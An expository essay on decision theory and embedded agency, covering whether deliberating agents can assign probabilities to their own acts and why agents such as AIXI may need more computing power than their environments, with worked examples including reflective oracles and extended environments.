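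In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) also rejects equating probabilities with betting rates. He is highly confident each night that he will fall asleep, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. So a bet can change the confidence it is supposed to measure even when the event isn't one of the agent's options. The betting argument therefore separates what a bet can influence from what it can't, which is a different distinction from the one between agent and environment.

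Hájek also argues against Levi that a rational agent needn't be certain she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain of this, she may not yet have worked out which option is best, and until she does, the worse option remains a serious possibility for her. And someone who is certain she will order red wine is still able to order white.

Whether the betting argument succeeds depends on what "probability" means. Liu and Price point out that Frank Ramsey's theory of the 1920s defines an agent's degrees of belief by her choices among gambles. They compare these choices to a row of switches whose settings reveal what she believes about everything else. The settings themselves can be observed directly, but the theory has no further switch to reveal how likely she thinks she is to set one of them a certain way.

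But the theory is easy to extend. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose phone predicts his behaviour from his past purchases and restaurant bookings. If we use the phone's probabilities wherever his own are missing, the combined model has probabilities for what he is about to do. Here too, the result depends on whether the modeller places the phone in the agent or in the environment. Liu and Price therefore consider much of the dispute terminological. Joyce calls a growing inclination to choose option a a strengthening belief, while Ramsey calls it an intention.

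### When a choice is evidence about the state

Spohn also has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. A decision maker chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so its probability doesn't affect her decision. The seaside road is worth 5.4 to the driver whether she has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of taking it.

The argument is less persuasive when a choice is evidence about the state. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. You can shoot at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 because he will have you tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. You belong to a group in which 30 per cent have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it.

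At first, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75 per cent of people who shoot have the lesion, so if you learn that you will shoot, the value of shooting falls to −5. If you learn that you won't, the probability of the lesion falls to 0.125 and the value of shooting rises to 7.5. Either decision therefore gives you a reason to reverse it.

Joyce uses a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent repeatedly revises the probabilities of her acts as their expected utilities change. The process settles when the lesion has a probability of 0.5 and both acts have an expected utility of 0. The final probability of shooting depends on what stays fixed during the revisions. It is 0.6 if the probability of the lesion given each act stays fixed, and 0.4 if the probability of each act given the lesion or its absence does. The second method is the first with acts and states exchanged.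 The first suits an agent who thinks the lesion doesn't influence her will, and the second suits one who thinks it partly causes her act. Joyce leans towards the second but has no principled argument against the first.

Spohn told Rabinowicz that a theory of how deliberation unfolds is entirely different from decision theory. Spohn may be right that it needs a different name, but that doesn't help the person with the gun, whose first calculation ignored relevant evidence. She needs a way to treat her inclination to shoot as evidence about the lesion. Assigning probabilities to her own acts is one way, though there may be others.

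### Savage and Jeffrey

Savage's decision theory assigns probabilities to states but not to acts, as Spohn and Levi want. It assigns expected utilities to acts and no utilities to states. Richard Jeffrey removed this division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, "It is sunny" and "I take the seaside road" are both propositions, and every proposition except a contradiction has both a probability and a utility, which he called its *desirability*. A proposition's desirability is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by the probability of each way given that the proposition is true.

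In the driver's case, the same calculation now applies to both rows and columns. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 in cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is worth 5 in any weather. Suppose her probabilities for rain, cloud and sun (0.2, 0.2 and 0.6) don't depend on which road she takes. If she assigns probability 0.5 to taking the seaside road, the desirability of sun is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6, and the desirability of rain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.

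| Probability of the seaside road | Desirability of the seaside road | Desirability of the highway | Desirability of sun | Desirability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 5 | 6.8 | 1.4 |

The desirability of a road depends on the probabilities of the weather, and the desirability of the weather depends on the probabilities of the roads. Spohn was right that the driver can choose a road without assigning probabilities to the roads, but she needs those probabilities to say how good the news of a sunny day would be. Hájek quotes a similar comparison by the philosopher Edward Elliott. Savage's theory doesn't use utilities for events either, yet nobody concludes that people have no preferences about events beyond their control.

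Unlike Savage's theory, Jeffrey's is formally symmetric between acts and states. Swapping which propositions count as acts and which count as states changes none of their probabilities or desirabilities. This symmetry doesn't give the weather preferences, because sun's desirability of 6 measures how welcome sun would be to the driver.

Levi rejects Jeffrey's theory as a logic of decision for this reason. He also denies Jeffrey's charge that Savage divided reality into different kinds of thing. On Levi's reading, Savage only restricted where probabilities and utilities apply within a problem, so the same proposition can be an act in one problem and a state in another, as Luke's vote is an act when Luke decides and a state when Kate does.

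Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of a state given an act, which is usually defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. As a compromise, Rabinowicz suggests taking such conditional probabilities as basic and leaving acts without probabilities of their own. This would require weaker axioms than Jeffrey's and would end the symmetry between acts and states.

### Aumann's game with the choices inside the states

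Aumann goes further than Jeffrey by treating choices and states alike for several people at once. In his 1987 paper, a state of the world specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what every player chooses. The players have a common prior over these states, so each player has a prior probability for his or her own choice.

Suppose Alice and Bob are driving towards opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and each can wait or go. In each cell, Alice's payoff comes first.

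| | Bob waits | Bob goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alice goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let the common prior give probability 1/3 to every cell except the one in which both drivers go. This could happen if a referee drew one of three cards and privately told each driver what to do. Neither driver has a reason to do anything else.

1. If Alice waits, Bob is equally likely to wait or go. Waiting is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 to her, and going would be worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.
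2. If Alice goes, Bob is certain to wait. Going is worth 7 to her, and waiting would be worth 6.
3. The payoffs and the prior are the same with the players exchanged, so the same holds for Bob.

The prior is therefore a correlated equilibrium, in which each player expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. In a Nash equilibrium where each waits independently with probability 2/3, each expects only about 4.67, because sometimes both go. Each player also waits with probability 2/3 in the correlated equilibrium, so the two equilibria differ only in how the choices depend on each other. We can't represent that dependence without a joint distribution over both players' choices.

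The general derivation follows the same steps. Let p(r, c) be the prior probability that the row player chooses r and the column player chooses c, and let u be the row player's payoff. A row player who knows that she is choosing r gives each c the probability p(r, c)/p(r). If she maximises expected utility, r must do at least as well as any alternative r′ against these probabilities. Multiplying by p(r) gives

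Σ p(r, c) [u(r, c) − u(r′, c)] ≥ 0, summing over c.

If she knows more than her own choice, the inequality holds for each thing she might know, so it holds on average. The correlated equilibria are by definition the distributions that satisfy these inequalities for both players.

Alice does not use her 2/3 probability of waiting to make her decision. Once she knows her choice, its probability is 1, and before that she has nothing to maximise in this model. The 2/3 is the probability assigned by an outside observer who doesn't yet know what either player will do. To this observer, Alice's choice and Bob's are uncertain events of the same kind.

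Levi objects that the common prior still gives each player a probability for his or her own choice. Rabinowicz agrees that it does, and doesn't know whether Aumann's result could hold without it. In the bridge game, much can be done without a common prior. Alice needs only her probabilities for Bob's choice given each of hers. The probability that he waits is 1/2 if she waits and 1 if she goes. Bob needs the same probabilities for her choice. Rabinowicz shows that four conditional probabilities of this kind determine the unconditional ones. If x is the probability that Alice waits and y the probability that Bob does, then x = 1 − y/2 and y = 1 − x/2, so both are 2/3.

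An observer can therefore assemble the prior from what each player believes about the other. Not every set of four conditional probabilities is consistent with a single prior, so assuming that these are is a substantive assumption. If Alice adopts Bob's conditional probabilities, she can use the same calculation to get a probability for her own choice. A strict follower of Levi would have to forbid her from combining his probabilities with hers while she deliberates.

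### The chooser and the observer

Hájek imagines that you know a lot about someone's options, wishes and habits, and form probabilities for what that person will do. You then discover that the person is you. He says it would be odd if your probabilities vanished, since you have lost no evidence.

This is a good objection to the claim that a deliberator *has* no probabilities for her acts, but it doesn't show what she may do with them. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the thesis as a claim about what a deliberator can rationally take into account. Joyce accepts something close to this. Liu and Price quote his principle that a rational agent, while deliberating, may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Levi and Joyce can therefore agree that the driver may disregard her record of taking the seaside road half the time, though neither would let her disregard the weather forecast.

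The difference arises because her decision can make a belief about the road true, but not a belief about the rain. *Prediction and Decision*, a 2026 paper from the Aristotelian Society, contrasts a decision, which gives you a view of your future based on your reasons for acting, with a prediction, which is based on evidence of what is likely. In its example, neuroscientists who control your thoughts through a brain implant tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them and predict that you will go, but you haven't decided to.

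The exemption doesn't cover all of a person's future choices. In a game that Rabinowicz describes, the first player can stop, which gives both players 9, or continue. If she continues, the second player can stop, which gives both 0, or continue. If he continues too, the first player chooses between 0 for both and 10 for both. Suppose she is sure that he will continue. She should then continue only if she thinks she has a probability of at least 0.9 of choosing 10 at the end. Her later choice is a state in her present problem, so evidence that she tends to slip at the last moment is as relevant as a forecast about any other state.

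The dispute is therefore mainly about how someone uses a model. A joint distribution over the agent's options and the environment's is formally symmetric. Under the strong thesis, an observer can still use one, but the agent cannot adopt it as her own while she chooses. A modeller who wants to represent only what the agent needs for that choice can write the restriction into the model's definition, as Savage did, which makes the model formally asymmetric. But the restriction applies to whoever is choosing, so at the bridge Alice's model has no probabilities for her own options and Bob's has none for his, while the observer's has probabilities for both.

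## Whether one side must be able to compute more than the other

The bridge game example left out how Alice and Bob arrived at their probabilities for each other's actions. If each has to work them out by reasoning about the other, a further asymmetry can appear. To predict everything its environment might do, an agent may need more computing power than anything in that environment. This asymmetry has nothing to do with the meaning of choice or belief.

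### AIXI and the environments it considers

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, is the best-known example. Like the agents of the loop, AIXI is a function from histories to actions, but each observation comes with a reward. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a *percept* eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The interaction ends after step m. In a form close to the one that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use, AIXI's choice is

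aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ),

where the maxima range over aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₘ in turn and the sums over eₜ, eₜ₊₁, …, eₘ. The last factor is

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), summing over environments ν.

- ν is a possible environment, and ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability it gives to those percepts if the agent takes those actions.
- K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose program is 10 bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.
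- ξ is the weighted mixture of all the environments. Those that gave a low probability to the percepts received so far contribute little to it, which is how AIXI learns.
- Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. "Arg max" means the action with the highest resulting value.
- The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. Some versions, such as the one in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), give later rewards less weight.

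As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI gets the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted in this way. It doesn't get the highest possible reward in every environment. AIXI itself is not computable. The class of environments it considers includes every computable environment and some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

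Now suppose that Alice and Bob are both AIXI. Alice's environment includes Bob, who is not computable, so that environment lies outside the class she considers. She assigns her true environment zero probability, and no evidence can raise it. The same is true for Bob, whose environment includes Alice. Some program in Alice's class may resemble Bob for a while, but the theorems that guarantee AIXI's learning don't apply.

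Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each assigns positive probability, "a grain of truth", to the others' actual strategies. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

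*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any single round but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. Whatever a player believes about which of these she faces, her best response is also in the class. If we add tit for tat, which repeats the other player's last move, her best response can fall outside the class. The paper calls this failure typical and says that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

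### Doing the opposite of what the agent predicts

No improvement on Hutter's formula could make AIXI computable without excluding some of its environments. This follows from a diagonal argument related to the one behind Cantor's theorem, which was used to show that no decision table with at least two outcomes is complete on both sides.

1. Suppose a person gets her forecasts from a program that always finishes. After any history, it outputs "rain" or "sun".
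2. Write a second program to produce the weather. Each morning it runs a copy of the forecasting program on the history so far and then does the opposite.
3. The forecasting program always finishes, so the weather program does too. The weather is therefore a computable environment.
4. The forecast is wrong every morning.
5. We can do this to any forecasting program, so no computable forecaster succeeds in every computable environment.

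Probabilistic forecasts have the same problem. The weather program can produce whichever outcome has the lower forecast probability, so the forecast never gives the actual weather a probability above one half. AIXI's mixture learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, so no program can compute its predictions.

The argument works in both directions. A person who can run the weather's program can act against any prediction it contains about her umbrella. The advantage goes to the side that can simulate the other and still have time to act. The argument also covers a class of environments that includes one designed to defeat the forecaster, so it doesn't imply that predicting the actual weather, which doesn't simulate anyone, requires an uncomputable forecaster.

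If each side tries to simulate the other, neither succeeds. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each has the other's code. If each runs the other's program, Alice has to simulate Bob simulating her simulating Bob, and so on without end, so neither ever moves.

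Alice and Bob could not both predict each other perfectly even if they got their predictions in some other way. If Alice chooses heads, Bob predicts it and chooses tails, but then Alice predicts that and chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that she chose heads. Starting from tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. Giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish, would not help. Such an oracle can't in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves, as both players now do.

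### Environments that simulate the agent

The weather program above contains a copy of one particular forecaster. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) defines environments that can simulate any agent they interact with. While an ordinary environment is a function of the history alone, an *extended* environment is also a function of the agent, so it can respond to what the agent would do in a situation that has not arisen.

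In one example, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. There, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing the button and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment simulates the agent to find out whether it would have pushed a button if there had been one, and gives it −1 if so and 1 if not.

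| | Room with a button (25%) | Room without a button (75%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent that always pushes** | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| **Agent that never pushes** | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each time the agent sees a button, pushing it gives 2 more reward than not pushing and doesn't reduce later rewards. Yet an agent that pushes buttons with probability p gets an average reward of 0.5 − p, so agents more disposed to push do worse overall. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and their average rewards were between −0.50 and −0.24. The lowest is about what an agent would get by pushing nearly every button.

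Unlike the weather program, this environment doesn't defeat the agent, since an agent that understood the rules could choose never to push the button. But nothing the agent observes in a room without a button explains its reward there, so to find the explanation it has to ask what it would do if there were one. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose measuring how well an agent reflects on itself by its average performance across extended environments. They also prove that an extended environment can reward two agents differently even if they behave identically in every ordinary environment, because their policies differ in a situation that neither would ever reach.

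This definition is formally asymmetric because the environment receives the agent as an input, but the agent doesn't receive the environment. In a Cartesian frame whose rows are complete policies, however, an extended environment isn't unusual. Each cell can contain any world, so the result may depend on any part of the policy, including what the agent would do with buttons that aren't there. The asymmetry appears only when we model the two sides as processes and ask what information each has when it moves. If we restored symmetry by giving each side the other as an input, the two could again simulate each other forever.

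### Putting both sides in one class

Fallenstein and her co-authors break the regress with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program sends the oracle a question about some program M and a number p: is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p? M may use the same oracle, and it may even be the program that sent the question. If M always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer

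- yes, if the probability is greater than p;
- no, if the probability is less than p;
- yes or no, possibly at random, if the probability is exactly p.

A program that does the opposite of what an oracle predicts shows why randomness helps. The program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

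1. If q is less than one half, the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half. The oracle must then always say yes, so q is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If q is greater than one half, the oracle must always say no, so q is 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If q is exactly one half, so is the probability of a 1, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

So the oracle tosses a fair coin, and the program can't do the opposite of a prediction that is itself a coin toss. Fallenstein and her co-authors prove that a single oracle can satisfy the conditions for all such programs at once.

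An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. We write a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. The agent never has to run its opponent's program, so it doesn't get stuck in a loop.

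In Matching Pennies, suppose Bob is more likely to choose heads than tails. Alice then chooses heads for certain, so Bob chooses tails for certain, which contradicts the assumption. The other unequal cases fail in the same way, so the only consistent result is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which both choose heads with probability one half. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly.

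The environment is now another program with access to the same oracle as the agent, and it may contain other agents that the model does not list separately. Fallenstein and colleagues object that classical game theory requires such a list, even though real-world players "are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds".

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI that belongs to the class it reasons about. The class contains every environment that a program can compute with the oracle's help. They prove that the Bayesian mixture over the class is also in the class, and that for every environment in the class, a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy. One such agent can therefore assign positive probability to an environment that contains another. This computable policy may have to choose randomly between equally good actions. A deterministic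 optimal policy always exists, but a program with the oracle typically can't compute it.

An agent can play badly even if the class of environments it considers includes the true one. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always chooses heads, so she wins two thirds of the rounds and he wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but neither experiments because both start out nearly certain that any departure from their habits would bring them zero reward forever.

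*Thompson sampling* solves this problem. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, then in any computable environment the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to 1. The agents needn't end up cooperating, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

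In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues report that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian players know the game they play repeatedly. The new paper supplies the missing proof, so the result now covers known games as well as unknown ones.

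### The price of a shared oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right answers, although nobody running it can tell how close it has come. Still, Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has proved for the original AIXI. Putting the agent in the same class as its environment seems to make the agent easier to compute. The theory's main limitation, which Wyeth and Hutter consider serious, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power and it is unclear how the theory treats an agent that improves its own program.

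The choice of oracle can also determine which equilibrium the players reach. The bridge game has two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits, and a third in which both choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. Who crosses first may therefore depend on which oracle Alice and Bob share, and not on anything about either of them. The oracle can't replace the referee with the three cards, because its answers to separate questions are independent, whereas the referee's recommendations are correlated.

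Alice and Bob are equals only because both rely on a third thing that belongs to neither. Their equality still refutes the claim that a Bayesian agent must be more powerful than its environment. It doesn't show how two ordinary programs could predict each other perfectly, which the diagonal argument still rules out for programs that can do the opposite of any prediction.

### Predicting one's own actions

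One way to try to avoid an oracle is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which applies a universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had generated both. But joint AIXI chooses the actions itself, and its choices again lie outside the class of programs it considers.

They test its mixture on a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. The original AIXI's mixture learns this environment whatever the actions are, because it takes them as given and predicts only the percepts.

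This is a worst-case result. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether Joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence of actions. They also show that the mixture learns any deterministic environment if its predictions are rescaled to add up to 1.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents have beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes both the agent and its environment, and the oracle ensures that the true universe is among those they consider. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about others like it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it can cooperate. This reasoning requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own actions, which Levi would not allow a deliberating agent to do.

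### One recipe, three sizes of model

Even without universal learners, an agent and an environment with the same kind of definition can differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) constructs the smallest predictive model of each side in the same way. Two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about everything that follows.

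- For the environment, the predictions are about future observations, given any possible sequence of future actions.
- For the agent, they are about future actions, given any possible sequence of future observations.
- For the joint process, they are about the actions and observations that this agent and this environment will actually produce together.

We can describe their main example with a hidden coin. At each step the agent either tosses the coin again or holds it as it is. A sensor then reports heads or tails and is wrong with a fixed probability, say 0.2. The agent's routine is to toss the coin and then hold it once. If the sensor reports heads after this hold, the agent holds the coin once more. Either way, it then starts again with a new toss.

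The environment's model needs infinitely many states. With this sensor, each report of heads multiplies the odds that the coin shows heads by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each report of tails divides them by 4. If someone keeps holding the coin and the sensor keeps reporting heads, the odds quadruple with every report and never return to an earlier value.

| Reports of heads in a row | Odds of heads | Probability of heads | Chance that the next report is heads if the coin is held |
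|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.791 |

The last column approaches 0.8 but never reaches it, so each further report of heads leads to a new prediction and hence a new state. The agent in the example never holds the coin more than twice in a row, but the environment's model has to cover every possible sequence of actions, including holding the coin forever.

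The agent's model needs only three states, one for each step of the routine: the toss, the first hold and the second hold. The joint model needs five. It has one state for the toss and two for the first hold, since the report after the toss may have been heads or tails. It has two more for the second hold, which follows either two reports of heads or a report of tails and then one of heads. The next toss makes all earlier reports irrelevant, so no further states are needed.

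Baltieri and colleagues also construct a model of the environment that covers only the actions this agent might take. It has six states, five corresponding to those of the joint model and one for any action outside the routine. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model. An agent that only needs to predict what will happen while it follows its routine can therefore use a far smaller model than one that wants to know what would happen if it did something else.

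The infinite model measures how hard the environment is to predict, not how hard it is to run. A program that simulates the coin only has to remember which side is up and generate random numbers. An observer who can't see the coin has to keep track of the evidence, which can accumulate without limit.

The definitions are the same for both sides apart from a shift in timing, so they don't explain why one side needs three states and the other infinitely many. If we swap the two and relabel their symbols, the coin and its sensor become the agent, whose model needs infinitely many states, and the routine becomes an environment with three, so neither role requires the larger model. Two sides can share a definition and still differ in complexity, just as Sarah and Steven are both players but have different preferences.
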